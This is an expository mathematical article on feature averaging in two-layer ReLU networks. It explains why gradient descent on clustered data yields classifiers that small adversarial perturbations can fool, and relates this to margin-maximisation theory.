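# Feature averaging in two-layer ReLU networks and why it leaves them open to adversarial perturbations

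## The network, the clustered data and the meaning of robustness

Feature averaging is a tendency of gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, to blend patterns that a network could keep apart. It occurs when a class contains several distinct kinds of input, such as cats, frogs and horses in the class "animal". A network with separate neurons for each kind would be hard to fool, but gradient descent tends to align every neuron with the average of all the kinds in its class. The resulting network classifies ordinary inputs almost perfectly, but a fairly small change to an input, chosen to fool the network, flips its answer. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, named the tendency and proved that it occurs in a simple type of network on artificial data.

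Inputs altered in this way are adversarial examples. Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to them in 2013, and researchers have since built many attacks and defences without settling why trained networks are so vulnerable. One possible explanation, for some data, is that no more robust classifier exists. Feature averaging is a different explanation, in which a more robust network exists but training fails to reach it. Proving this requires a network simple enough to analyse and data for which a robust classifier is known to exist.

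### The network and its training

The network takes an input x, a list of d numbers (for an image, the brightness values of its pixels), and returns a single number f(x). A positive output means class +1 and a negative output means class −1. Between input and output sit 2m hidden neurons. Neuron r has a weight vector w_r, also a list of d numbers, and a bias b_r, which is a single number. It computes w_r·x + b_r, where the dot stands for the inner product, and passes the result through the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The output is the average over the first m neurons minus the average over the other m:

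f(x) = (1/m) Σ_{r=1}^{m} ReLU(w_r·x + b_r) − (1/m) Σ_{r=m+1}^{2m} ReLU(w_r·x + b_r)

The first m neurons, called positive neurons, can only increase the output, and the others, called negative neurons, can only decrease it. A neuron "points" in the direction of its weight vector, which is the direction it responds to most strongly among inputs of a given length. The weights and biases form the first layer, and the factors +1/m and −1/m form the second. Li and colleagues keep the second layer fixed and train only the first, a common simplification in this kind of theory. The earlier papers on the same question train both layers.

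Training uses n examples x_i with labels y_i, each +1 or −1. The product q = y·f(x) is the margin of an example, positive when the network classifies the example correctly. The logistic loss turns the margin into a penalty:

ℓ(q) = log(1 + e^(−q))

The penalty is 0.69 at q = 0 and 0.007 at q = 5, and it never reaches zero. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient of the average loss L with respect to all the weights and biases, written together as θ, and takes a small step downhill, from θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the learning rate. Each example's contribution to the gradient is weighted by 1/(1 + e^q), so badly fitted examples count for more than well fitted ones. Several of the proofs use gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent for infinitely small steps, because a smooth path is easier to analyse than a sequence of jumps. The starting weights are random, and "small initialisation"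 means they are so small that the first updates determine the direction of each neuron's weight vector.

Doubling every weight and bias in the first layer doubles every margin but changes no predictions, so the network is exactly as easy to fool as before. The size of a margin therefore doesn't tell us how far an input is from the decision boundary.

### Clusters inside classes

In the data model of Li and colleagues, each example comes about in three steps:

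1. Pick one of k clusters at random, each with probability 1/k.
2. Take the label from the cluster. Every cluster belongs permanently to class +1 or to class −1.
3. Set x = μ_j + ξ, where μ_j is the centre of the chosen cluster and ξ is noise, with d coordinates drawn independently from the standard normal distribution.

The centres μ_i all have length √d and are orthogonal to each other. They are the "features" in "feature averaging". The ratio of positive to negative clusters stays between 1/c and c for some fixed constant c, so the classes are nearly balanced. The training set contains the inputs and their binary labels, but not which cluster each input came from.

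For example, class +1 could be "animal", with cats, frogs and horses as its clusters, and class −1 could be "vehicle", with trucks, ships and aeroplanes. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, use the terms subclasses and superclasses, and one of their tests on real data sorts handwritten digits into even and odd, so that each digit is a subclass. The animal and vehicle example is misleading in that a cat looks more like a dog than like a truck, whereas in the model any two cluster centres are √(2d) apart, whether or not they share a label, so the clusters of a class have only their label in common.

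The noise is about as long as the centres. Its squared length is a sum of d squared standard normal numbers, each with mean 1, so its length is close to √d. Li and colleagues show that the length differs from √d by at most 2 ln d, except with probability at most 2d^(−ln d) for each example. The typical difference is smaller, about 0.7 whatever the dimension. The noise is also nearly orthogonal to the centre, because their inner product is typically of size √d, which is much smaller than d. By Pythagoras, the input's squared length is therefore about d + d, and its length about √(2d).

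The clusters hardly overlap, even though the noise and the signal are equally long. The noise is spread over all d directions and amounts to about 1 along any single direction, while the centre has its whole length √d along one direction. In the simulations of Li and colleagues, d is 3,072 and k is 10, with five clusters in each class. Projecting an input onto the direction of its own centre gives about 55, and projecting it onto any other centre's direction gives about 0, each give or take 1.

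The literature uses two length scales. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, and later Li and colleagues use centres of length √d, which is about the length of a vector whose d coordinates each have size about 1. Min and Vidal use centres of length 1 and noise with variance α²/d in each coordinate, so the noise has length about α. With α = 1, their model is the one above scaled down by a factor of √d. From here on, all lengths follow the √d scale, and lengths from papers with unit-length centres are multiplied by √d.

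| Quantity | √d scale | At d = 3,072 | Unit scale (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a centre | √d | 55.4 | 1 |
| Noise along one direction | 1 | 1 | 1/√d |
| Total length of the noise | about √d | 55.4 | about 1 |
| Length of an input | about √(2d) | 78.4 | about √2 |
| Distance between two centres | √(2d) | 78.4 | √2 |

The models also differ a little in their assumptions. Frei and colleagues allow slightly correlated centres and noise with any standard deviation up to 1 in each coordinate. Li and colleagues assume exactly orthogonal centres and, for simplicity, a standard deviation of 1.

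### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and robust radius

An adversarial perturbation is a vector ρ, short by some agreed measure, such that the network classifies x correctly and x + ρ wrongly. Length here means Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared coordinates, unless stated otherwise. Clean accuracy is the probability that the network classifies a fresh example correctly as it stands. Robust accuracy at radius δ is stricter:

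robust accuracy at δ = P[ sign f(x + ρ) = y for every ρ with ‖ρ‖ ≤ δ ]

An example counts as lost if even one perturbation of length at most δ makes the network misclassify it. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy at δ = 0 and cannot rise as δ grows. The robust radius is the largest δ at which robust accuracy stays near 100%. In the theorems, "near" is meant asymptotically, so Li and colleagues call a network δ-robust if the share of examples lost at radius δ goes to zero as the dimension d grows. Most results therefore give the robust radius only up to a constant factor, for example as "of order √d".

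Other papers define robustness slightly differently. Frei and colleagues call a network R(d)-robust if, for almost all fresh inputs, no perturbation much shorter than R(d) changes the network's own answer, whether or not that answer is right. Using the network's answer instead of the correct label makes little difference when clean accuracy is near 100%. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, use a "robustness margin", the length of the shortest perturbation that makes the network misclassify any one of the training examples. Unlike the margin y·f(x), it is a distance, and a single example near the decision boundary can determine it.

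Researchers can't test every perturbation, so they usually run a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, which uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input to search for a harmful perturbation within the allowed radius. The search can miss one that exists, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper estimate.

Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved that no classifier on these data withstands perturbations of length √(d/2), which is about 39 at d = 3,072. If an example from a positive cluster is shifted towards the centre of a negative cluster by half the difference between the two centres, the result is their midpoint plus noise. An example from the negative cluster, shifted halfway in the other direction, has exactly the same distribution, so any classifier errs on at least half of the examples in the pair. With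 equally many positive and negative clusters, all of them can be paired this way, and robust accuracy at this radius is at most 50%.

A classifier can almost reach this upper bound. When d is large, a rule that assigns each input to the nearest centre and returns that centre's label has a robust radius just below √(d/2). Min and Vidal show that the rule with the fewest possible errors on clean data behaves nearly the same way. These data therefore force no trade-off between accuracy and robustness, which is a large part of their appeal as a test case. As Frei and colleagues point out, if positive and negative examples lay close together, every classifier would be fragile, and one could hardly attribute this to the training algorithm.

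These changes are visible, since a perturbation of length 39 is half as long as the input. It is still shorter than the noise already in every input, which has length 55. Random noise of that length does no harm because so little of it falls along any one direction, whereas an attacker can put the perturbation's whole length into the direction that matters for the classification.

### Implicit bias, and why it need not protect

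A network with more weights than training examples can fit its data in infinitely many ways, most of which do badly on new data. Yet gradient descent tends to find solutions that do well, even without a term in the loss that rewards simplicity. This tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well is the algorithm's implicit bias. Vardi (2022) surveys the theory in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*. The clearest case is a linear classifier, which predicts the sign of w·x. If the input has more dimensions than there are training examples, infinitely many directions w can separate the two classes. Gradient flow on the logistic loss converges to the one that keeps the nearest training example as far from the boundary as possible, which favours both generalisation and robustness.

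In a network with hidden neurons, training still tends to enlarge the margins relative to the size of the weights, but this does not necessarily move the decision boundary farther from the training points in input space. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, showed that enlarging these margins can conflict with robustness. But Smorodinsky and colleagues analyse an example with two neurons and two training points in which gradient descent approaches the most robust boundary, though extremely slowly.

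The clustered data make it fairly easy to see how an accurate classifier can be fragile. Clean accuracy depends only on where ordinary inputs fall. Along any fixed direction, the noise moves an input more than 5 units from its cluster centre less than once in a million draws. Neither the training set nor a clean test set therefore contains information about how a network classifies inputs moved 15 or 20 units from their centre in a direction an attacker chooses. Two networks can agree on practically every ordinary input while their decision boundaries lie at very different distances from it, and no term in the logistic loss measures that distance directly. The implicit bias of training determines which of the two networks it produces.

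### From the first proof to the conjecture and its resolution

Vardi and colleagues began this line of work in February 2022 by proving that gradient flow on nearly orthogonal training points ends at non-robust networks, although robust ones exist. In March 2023 Frei and colleagues extended the result from single points to clusters, and from training examples to new ones. Both proofs show that the trained network is non-robust, but neither identifies which network it is. In May 2024 Min and Vidal conjectured that a two-layer ReLU network trained from small initialisation ends up close, apart from an overall scale factor, to the averaged network, in which every neuron points at its own class average. Li and colleagues proved this for gradient descent with a fixed second layer, and presented the proof at ICLR in April 2025. The second half of the conjecture concerns networks with a different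 activation function in place of the ReLU, and Min and Vidal proved a version of it in an ICML paper in July 2025.

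## Two ways to classify the clusters, and the perturbation that separates them

A two-layer ReLU network can classify these clusters correctly in at least two ways. It can use one direction per class, the average of that class's cluster centres, or it can use one neuron per cluster. Both networks are almost perfect on clean data, but a much smaller perturbation is enough to make the first misclassify an input than the second. This perturbation moves the input a little along the direction of every centre at once.

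### The averaged network and the per-cluster network

Let J₊ be the set of positive clusters, |J₊| their number and μ₊ the average of their centres, and let J₋, |J₋| and μ₋ be the same for the negative class. Li and colleagues define the averaged network as

f_avg(x) = |J₊| · ReLU(μ₊·x) − |J₋| · ReLU(μ₋·x)

or any positive multiple of it, since multiplying the output by a constant changes no prediction. The formula has only two neurons because hidden neurons with the same weights and the same sign act as one.

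The class average matches no single cluster well. With d = 3,072 and five clusters per class, each centre has length 55.4, but their average has length 24.8 and makes an angle of 63° with each of them. The factor |J₊| compensates for this. Because |J₊|μ₊ is the sum of the positive centres, the first term equals μ_i·μ_i = d at the centre μ_i of any positive cluster, however many clusters the class has. The second term is zero there because every negative centre is orthogonal to μ_i.

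The per-cluster network gives each cluster its own neuron:

f_dec(x) = Σ_{j∈J₊} ReLU(μ_j·x − d/2) − Σ_{l∈J₋} ReLU(μ_l·x − d/2)

With a bias of −d/2, a neuron outputs zero unless μ_j·x exceeds d/2. At the centre of positive cluster i, the neuron for that cluster outputs d/2 and all the others output zero. Frei and colleagues had used the same construction with weights 4μ_j/d and biases of −2, which multiplies the output by 4/d and keeps the threshold on μ_j·x at d/2.

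The same architecture can represent both networks. The simulations of Li and colleagues use ten hidden neurons, five of each sign, for ten clusters, which is exactly enough for one neuron per cluster. So a shortage of neurons can't be the reason gradient descent ends up at the averaged network in those simulations.

### Why both networks classify clean data

Both networks respond only to the projections of the input onto the centre directions, u_j = μ_j·x/√d, and ignore everything else about it. An input from cluster i has u_i ≈ √d and all other projections near 0, each with noise of standard deviation 1. Divided by √d, the two networks become

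averaged: ReLU(sum of u_j over J₊) − ReLU(sum of u_l over J₋)

per-cluster: sum of ReLU(u_j − √d/2) over J₊ − sum of ReLU(u_l − √d/2) over J₋

In the averaged network, an input from a positive cluster produces a positive sum of about 55.4 and a negative sum of about 0. Noise from all ten projections gives the difference between the sums a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2. The network errs only if this noise reverses the difference of 55.4, which is 17.5 standard deviations. In the per-cluster network, the neuron for the input's cluster is 27.7 above its threshold and each of the others is 27.7 below, with noise that has a standard deviation of about 1. The chance of an error is below 10⁻⁶⁰ in both networks.

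### The attack on the averaged network

Suppose an attacker starts at the noiseless centre of positive cluster 1, where u₁ = 55.4 and the other nine projections are 0. The attacker lowers the projections for the five positive clusters by 5.54 each and raises those for the five negative clusters by the same amount. This reduces u₁ to 49.9 and the other four positive-cluster projections to −5.54, so the positive-cluster sum falls to 49.9 − 4 × 5.54 = 27.7. The negative-cluster sum rises to 5 × 5.54 = 27.7. The two neurons now have equal outputs, so the network's output is zero. Because the ten directions are orthogonal, the perturbation has length √10 × 5.54 = 17.5.

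The general case works the same way. If the attacker changes every projection by s, the positive sum becomes √d − |J₊|s and the negative sum becomes |J₋|s. They are equal when s = √d/k, since |J₊| + |J₋| = k. Written as a vector, the perturbation is

ρ = −(1/k) (Σ_{j∈J₊} μ_j − Σ_{l∈J₋} μ_l)

and its length is √k · √d/k = √(d/k). Any slightly longer step in the same direction turns the output negative.

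A small perturbation can change the classification because its effects add up faster than its length. Changing k projections by s each shifts the difference between the sums by ks, but the perturbation is only √k·s long. An attacker who moved along a single centre direction would have to go the full 55.4. Splitting the change between two directions reduces the length to 39.2, and splitting it among all ten, at about 5.5 each, reduces it to 17.5. The noise also changes all ten projections, by about 1 each, but with random signs, so most of its effects cancel and the classification stays the same.

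The attacked input still clearly belongs to its own cluster, with a projection of 49.9 onto its own centre and at most 5.5 onto any other. The averaged network can't use this difference because it adds up the projections within each class and compares only the totals.

No shorter perturbation works at the centre. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a perturbation of length L changes the difference between the sums by at most √k·L, so overcoming the difference of √d takes a length of at least √(d/k). The only other way to lose the positive output is to push the positive sum down to zero, which takes a length of √(d/|J₊|), here 24.8. Min and Vidal (2024) proved the corresponding statement for noisy inputs. The averaged network withstands almost all attacks slightly shorter than √(d/k), but fails against the perturbation above when its length is slightly more than √(d/k).

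On noisy inputs, the perturbation length needed to change the classification varies by about 1 between inputs, because that is the size of the noise along the attack direction. At d = 3,072 and k = 10, robust accuracy is therefore about 99% at radius 15, 50% at 17.5 and under 1% at 20.

In the proof for trained networks, Li and colleagues use a perturbation of length 2(1 + c)√(d/k), where c bounds the ratio of the class sizes. With equal classes and k = 10, this is 4√(d/k), or 70, and no classifier could withstand a perturbation of that length on these data. The theorem establishes how the robust radius shrinks as the number of clusters grows, but showing that the averaged network is less robust than it could be with only ten clusters requires the exact calculation.

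The same vector ρ fools the network on every positive example, and −ρ does so on every negative one. The attacker needs to know only an input's label, not which cluster it came from. Frei and colleagues connect this to universal adversarial perturbations, where one fixed perturbation fools a network on many inputs.

### Biases do not repair the averaged network

Li and colleagues show that the averaged network fails at a radius of order √(d/k) whatever biases it has, provided its clean accuracy is near 100%. The comparison above is therefore fair, even though the per-cluster network has biases and the averaged network doesn't.

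A larger bias on the positive neuron moves the decision boundary away from the positive clusters and towards the negative ones by the same distance. Clean accuracy also limits the shift, because biases that differ by more than d would misclassify a whole class.

Giving both neurons the threshold d/2 doesn't help either, because one large projection and many small ones can have the same sum. At d = 3,072 with five clusters per class, an attacker can bring the output to zero with a perturbation of length 12.4, by lowering the five positive projections by 5.54 each. Making the output negative still takes a perturbation of length 17.5.

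### Per-cluster weights without a threshold

It would be natural to credit the robustness of the per-cluster network to its weights, since each neuron points at a real cluster centre and the averaged neurons point between them. The weights alone achieve rather little, however. Take the same weights and remove the threshold:

f_sum(x) = Σ_{j∈J₊} ReLU(μ_j·x) − Σ_{l∈J₋} ReLU(μ_l·x)

This network also classifies clean data well. Min and Vidal bound its clean error by a quantity that shrinks exponentially in d/k². But at the centre of a positive cluster, every negative neuron is exactly at its activation threshold. An attacker can raise the inputs to all of these neurons at once, and each then contributes to the output, however small the increase.

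At the centre of cluster 1, suppose the attacker lowers u₁ by a and raises each negative projection by b. The output is zero when √d − a = |J₋|b. The length of the perturbation is √(a² + |J₋|b²), and it is smallest when a = b = √d/(1 + |J₋|), which gives

length = √(d / (1 + |J₋|))

With five negative clusters, the attacker lowers u₁ from 55.4 to 46.2 and raises each of the five negative projections to 9.24, so that they sum to 46.2. This perturbation has length 22.6, compared with 17.5 for the averaged network. For an example from the negative class, |J₊| replaces |J₋|.

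The improvement comes from the other positive clusters. Their neurons already output zero and can't go lower, so the attacker gains nothing by moving against their centres, whereas those moves lowered the positive sum in the averaged network. The attacker now also has to know the input's own cluster. The universal direction ρ still works, but only at a length of 29.2, because part of the movement has no effect.

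The advantage stays small however many clusters there are. With equal classes and large k, √(d/(1 + k/2)) is close to √(2d/k), which is only √2 times the radius of the averaged network. Both radii shrink like 1/√k. The robustness theorem in Min and Vidal's 2024 paper therefore covers per-cluster neurons whose outputs are raised to a power of 2 or more, but not the plain ReLU sum.

### What the threshold does

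With the threshold at d/2, a negative neuron outputs zero until its projection has risen by √d/2, or 27.7. Raising five projections by only 5 or 10 each therefore makes the perturbation longer without changing the output. Bringing all five to their thresholds would take a perturbation of length √5 × 27.7 = 62, which is longer than the centre.

Lowering u₁ by 27.7 switches off the neuron for cluster 1 and brings the output to zero. To make the output negative, the attacker must also raise the projection for one negative cluster past 27.7. The two changes are orthogonal, so their combined length is √(27.7² + 27.7²) = 39.2, which is √(d/2). Raising the projections for more negative clusters only makes the perturbation longer.

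With a perturbation of size between 27.7 and 39.2, an attacker can force the network's output to exactly zero but cannot give it the wrong sign. Whether a zero output counts as an error depends on the convention. Li and colleagues assign it to class −1, so a positive example can be misclassified at 27.7, but a negative one only beyond 39.2. Min and Vidal count it as an error for both classes, so the robust radius is √d/2 for both.

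The published guarantees cover smaller perturbations. Li and colleagues prove robustness up to √d/3, which is 18.5 here. In that range, the right neuron always stays above its threshold and the others stay below theirs. Frei and colleagues, who allow slightly correlated centres, prove robustness up to √d/8, or 6.9. That is far below the averaged network's 17.5, so with ten clusters this guarantee alone wouldn't show that the per-cluster network is more robust. It is still enough for their purpose, because √d/8 doesn't depend on k, and the averaged network's √(d/k) falls below it once k exceeds 64.

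Frei and colleagues explain the difference between robust and non-robust networks by how sensitive their outputs are to changes in the input. Near a clean input, the thresholded network's output changes only along one centre direction, while the output of a linear classifier built from all the centres changes along all k. The averaged network behaves like that linear classifier when both of its neurons are active, which is the case when the attack above reaches a tie. Its output at a centre is d and changes by √(kd) per unit of movement in the worst direction, so a perturbation of length d/√(kd) = √(d/k) is enough to cancel it. The thresholded network's output is d/2 and its rate of change is √d, so the corresponding length is √d/2.

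A threshold of d/2 is convenient for a proof because it lies halfway between the two input levels of a neuron, d and 0, but a lower threshold makes the network more robust. With the threshold at d/4, switching off the neuron for cluster 1 takes a perturbation of length 41.6. The shortest successful attack has length 39.2. It lowers the projection onto u₁ and raises one negative projection, by 27.7 each. Spreading the rise over two negative clusters takes a length of 40.0, and over five it takes 45.3. If the threshold is too low, however, the attacker can again combine many small contributions, as with the plain sum.

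### A maximum or a softmax instead

One can also stop the attacker from adding up small contributions by changing how the network combines its neurons. Replacing the sum over each class with a maximum gives the rule

f_max(x) = max_{j∈J₊} μ_j·x − max_{l∈J₋} μ_l·x

Only the largest negative projection now counts, so raising five of them is no better than raising one. The attacker lowers u₁ and raises one negative projection until the two are equal, which again takes a perturbation of length √(d/2). Since all the centres have the same length, the centre with the largest inner product is also the nearest, so this is the nearest-cluster rule.

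A softmax is a smooth version of the same idea. It turns a list of numbers z₁, …, z_k into probabilities proportional to e^(z_j), so a number that exceeds the others by more than a few units gets almost all of the probability. The network that Li and colleagues train on cluster labels has no biases, and they point out that the softmax plays a similar role to the threshold. It does so only if the outputs are large enough, because when all the z_j are close to zero, e^(z_j) is nearly 1 + z_j, and comparing the total probabilities of two equally large classes is nearly the same as comparing the sums of their outputs.

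### The ceiling for any classifier

The radius √(d/2) is also the upper limit on robustness for any classifier on these data. The earlier pairing argument applies when the two classes have the same number of clusters. Min and Vidal (2025) proved more generally that any classifier fails at this radius on at least a fraction min(|J₊|, |J₋|)/k of the examples.

The proof deals with all pairs of positive and negative clusters at once. For a fixed draw of the noise ξ, the classifier's outputs can be arranged in a table with a row for each positive cluster i and a column for each negative cluster l. The entry in row i and column l is f((μ_i + μ_l)/2 + ξ), the output at the midpoint of the two centres plus the noise. An attacker with radius √(d/2) can move μ_i + ξ to the input for any entry in row i, and μ_l + ξ to the input for any entry in column l. Positive cluster i therefore fails if any entry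 in its row is zero or negative, and negative cluster l fails if any entry in its column is zero or positive.

If every row contains such an entry, all the positive clusters fail. Otherwise, some row is entirely positive, so every column contains a positive entry and all the negative clusters fail. At least min(|J₊|, |J₋|) clusters therefore fail for every draw of the noise. Since the clusters are equally likely, averaging over the noise gives the stated share.

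The bound can't be improved in general. With three positive and seven negative clusters, a classifier that always predicts "negative" is wrong on exactly 30% of the examples, and no perturbation changes its prediction. Such a classifier is useless, so the bound matters only for classifiers that are also accurate on clean data.

### The nearest-cluster rule almost reaches it

The most accurate classifier for clean data, called the Bayes-optimal classifier, works out which class is more probable given the input. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the probability that x came from cluster j is proportional to exp(−‖x − μ_j‖²/2). Expanding the square leaves exp(μ_j·x) and factors that are the same for every cluster, because all the centres have the same length. The classifier is therefore the sign of

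f*(x) = Σ_{j∈J₊} exp(μ_j·x) − Σ_{l∈J₋} exp(μ_l·x)

The Bayes-optimal classifier compares sums, as the non-robust networks above do, but the exponential makes the largest term dominate. The logarithm of a sum of five exponentials exceeds the largest exponent by at most ln 5, or about 1.6. At a cluster centre, the exponents are 3,072 for the right cluster and 0 for the others. An attacker who raises all five negative projections instead of one shortens the perturbation by at most 0.02. The classifier is therefore practically the nearest-cluster rule, as Min and Vidal show.

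They also give a lower bound on its robust accuracy. At radius √(d/2) − s, the classifier fails on at most a fraction 2k·exp(−s²/16) of the examples, provided s isn't extremely small. For k = 10 and a failure rate of 1%, s must be about 11, so the bound guarantees a radius of 28. This is pessimistic for the nearest-cluster rule, where the distance from an input to the boundary with any one negative cluster is 39.2 plus noise of standard deviation 1. Summing the failure probabilities for five negative clusters gives a robust accuracy above 99% at radius 36. In both calculations s stays fixed as d grows, so it becomes negligible relative to √(d/2).

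No information about attacks enters this rule. It follows from clean accuracy alone, if one demands the lowest possible error and knows the distribution.

### How large the perturbations are

The table compares the classifiers for an example at the centre of a positive cluster, with d = 3,072 and five clusters in each class. The last column relates the perturbation to the length of a typical noisy input, which is √(2d) ≈ 78.4.

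| Classifier | Length of the shortest attack | Value | Share of input length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged network | √(d/k) | 17.5 | 22% |
| Per-cluster sum, no threshold | √(d/(1 + \|J₋\|)) | 22.6 | 29% |
| Per-cluster network, threshold d/2: output reaches zero | √d/2 | 27.7 | 35% |
| Per-cluster network, threshold d/2: output changes sign | √(d/2) | 39.2 | 50% |
| Nearest-cluster rule | √(d/2) | 39.2 | 50% |

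The averaged network's robust radius is smaller than the achievable radius by a factor of √(k/2), or 2.2 at k = 10. The perturbation is small relative to the achievable radius, but it isn't imperceptible, as adversarial perturbations usually are. Its length of 17.5 is more than a fifth of the input's, and it changes each coordinate by about 0.3 on average, when the noise in each coordinate is 1. If the inputs were images, anyone who compared the two versions would easily see the change.

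With one cluster in each class, k is 2 and √(d/k) equals the ceiling. There is nothing to average, so the averaged network is as robust as any classifier can be. A gap appears only as the number of clusters grows. At k = 100 and the same d, the perturbation used to attack the averaged network shrinks to 5.5, or 7% of the input's length, while the ceiling remains at 39.2. The network still misclassifies fewer than one in ten million clean inputs.

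The attack's length is 1/√(2k) of the input's length, whatever the dimension, so reducing it to 1% would take 5,000 clusters. The dimension would also have to grow, because a typical clean input lies √(d/k) standard deviations from the decision boundary, and 5,000 orthogonal centres wouldn't fit in a space with d = 3,072. With d = 125,000, they would fit, and the boundary would be 5 standard deviations away, enough for the averaged network to classify clean data almost perfectly.

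## Why margin maximisation favours averaged weights

The logistic loss never reaches zero, so training keeps changing a network after it has classified every training example correctly. The weights grow without limit, but their direction converges, and the direction alone determines the predictions. The first proofs that gradient descent ends at non-robust networks use a theorem about which directions the weights can converge to.

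### The margin theorem

The theorem covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the trained weights and biases θ by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^L, for some fixed L. A two-layer ReLU network has L = 2 if training changes both layers and L = 1 if the second layer stays fixed. Networks with skip connections, or with biases after the first layer, are not homogeneous.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, connected gradient flow on such networks with the following problem:

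minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i·f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example i

The solution is the network with the smallest weights among those that give every example a margin of at least 1. Equivalently, its smallest margin is as large as possible relative to ‖θ‖^L. Lyu and Li call this ratio the normalised margin.

The theorem applies once the summed logistic loss falls below ln 2. An example with margin zero would contribute ln 2 by itself, so from then on the network classifies all the data correctly. The loss then goes to zero, the length of θ goes to infinity, and any direction that θ keeps returning to is the direction of a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point of the problem. A KKT point meets the first-order conditions for an optimum, much as a point with zero gradient does in a problem without constraints. Lyu and Li left open whether the direction of θ converges, and for some smooth homogeneous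 functions it can fail to converge. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, proved that it does converge for ordinary network layers.

The bias towards large margins comes from the tail of the loss. An example with a large margin q has a weight of about e^(−q) in the gradient, so one with margin 10 counts about 150 times as much as one with margin 15. As the weights grow, the gaps between margins also grow, and the examples with the smallest margins dominate the gradient. Lyu and Li made this precise with a smoothed version of the normalised margin, which replaces the smallest margin with the logarithm of one over the summed loss. They split the motion of θ into growth and rotation, and showed that any rotation increases the smoothed margin. Because the smoothed margin has an upper bound, the rotation must become small relative to the growth.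 θ is then nearly parallel to the direction of steepest descent, which is the main KKT condition.

For a two-layer network f(x) = Σ_r a_r·ReLU(w_r·x + b_r), the condition takes a concrete form. There must be numbers λ_i ≥ 0, one per training example, such that for every neuron r

w_r = a_r Σ_i λ_i y_i s_ir x_i and b_r = a_r Σ_i λ_i y_i s_ir

Here s_ir is 1 if neuron r is active on example i, 0 if it is inactive, and any value between 0 and 1 if it is exactly at its threshold. A similar equation holds for a_r. All margins must be at least 1, and λ_i must be zero for any example whose margin exceeds 1. Each neuron's weight vector is therefore a weighted sum of training inputs, with a plus sign for inputs of the neuron's own class and a minus sign for the others.

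### Averaged weights are cheaper

Margin maximisation favours the network with the smallest ½‖θ‖² among those that reach a margin of 1 on the clusters. To compare networks simply, we give the centres length 1, ignore the noise and the biases, and train both layers. Each neuron adds ½(‖w‖² + a²) to ½‖θ‖², but its output depends only on the product of the two layers. For a given product, this contribution is smallest when ‖w‖ and |a| are equal, and it is then |a|·‖w‖. Gradient flow from a small initialisation keeps the layers roughly balanced in this way, as Vardi explains in his survey.

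Suppose one neuron covers a whole class of k/2 clusters. The vector |a|w must have an inner product of at least 1 with each centre. The shortest such vector is the sum of the centres, which has length √(k/2). With a separate neuron for each cluster, each vector must have length 1, so the lengths for the class add up to k/2. For k = 10, the total length over both classes is about 4.5 with averaged neurons and 10 with separate ones.

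The difference arises because the lengths of separate weight vectors add, while orthogonal parts of one vector combine by Pythagoras's theorem, as the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. The attack on the averaged network is short for the same reason, because it moves the input along k orthogonal directions at once. Merging only some clusters saves less, because √(p + q) is always smaller than √p + √q. No other network without biases does better than the averaged one on these centres. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a neuron that contributes c to the total being minimised produces outputs at the k/2 centres of its class that add up to at most c√(k/2). The class needs outputs totalling at least k/2, so its neurons must together contribute at least √(k/2).

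Margin maximisation still favours averaged weights when the second layer is fixed, as in Li and colleagues' work. With five neurons per class and the factor 1/m in front, the squared weight norm is 25 for the averaged network and 125 for the network with one neuron per cluster.

### A margin in weight space is not a distance

For a linear classifier, small weights at margin 1 mean a large distance between the data and the decision boundary. Lyu and Li hoped something similar would hold for networks. They pointed out that the normalised margin gives a lower bound on the distance, and measured better robustness in image classifiers after longer training.

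The lower bound is correct, but it can rank a less robust network above a more robust one. Moving an input by one unit changes the output by at most the sum of |a_r|·‖w_r‖ over all neurons, so a network with margin 1 withstands perturbations of length up to one divided by that sum. The table compares this guarantee with the actual radius at a cluster centre, for d = 3,072 and k = 10. The sums are for unit-length centres and leave out the biases, while the radii are on the √d scale.

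| Network | Weight cost | Guaranteed radius | Actual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged network | 4.5 | 12.4 | 17.5 |
| Per-cluster sum, no threshold | 10 | 5.5 | 22.6 |
| Per-cluster network, threshold d/2 | 20 | 2.8 | 27.7 |

The network with the smallest weight norm has the best robustness guarantee but the smallest actual robustness radius. The guarantee assumes that all the neurons respond to the perturbation at once and in the harmful direction. That is nearly true of the averaged network, but in the thresholded network most neurons don't respond at all.

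Biases widen the gap because they also count towards ‖θ‖. With centres of length √d, a thresholded neuron that outputs 1 at its own centre has a weight vector of length 2/√d, or 0.036, and a bias of −1, so nearly all of its norm comes from the bias. ‖θ‖² is then about 124 times as large for the whole thresholded network as for the averaged one.

### What the KKT conditions allow

The comparison of weight norms is only an illustration, because gradient flow need not reach the network with the smallest weights. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives an example with two positive training points, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), and two neurons. If one neuron starts out active on both points and the other on neither, the inactive neuron never changes. The active neuron has to fit both points alone, which brings half the squared norm of the weights to 4,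 compared with 1.94 if each neuron fitted one point. The end point is a KKT point but not a local optimum, and this outcome has a constant probability under standard random initialisation. The gap grows without bound as the two points approach opposite directions.

In that example, sharing a neuron takes a larger total weight norm than using separate neurons, because the points are 152° apart. For two points of unit length at an angle φ, a shared neuron needs a norm of 1/cos(φ/2), which is below the total of 2 for separate neurons only when φ is under 120°. Orthogonal cluster centres are 90° apart, so sharing takes less norm for them.

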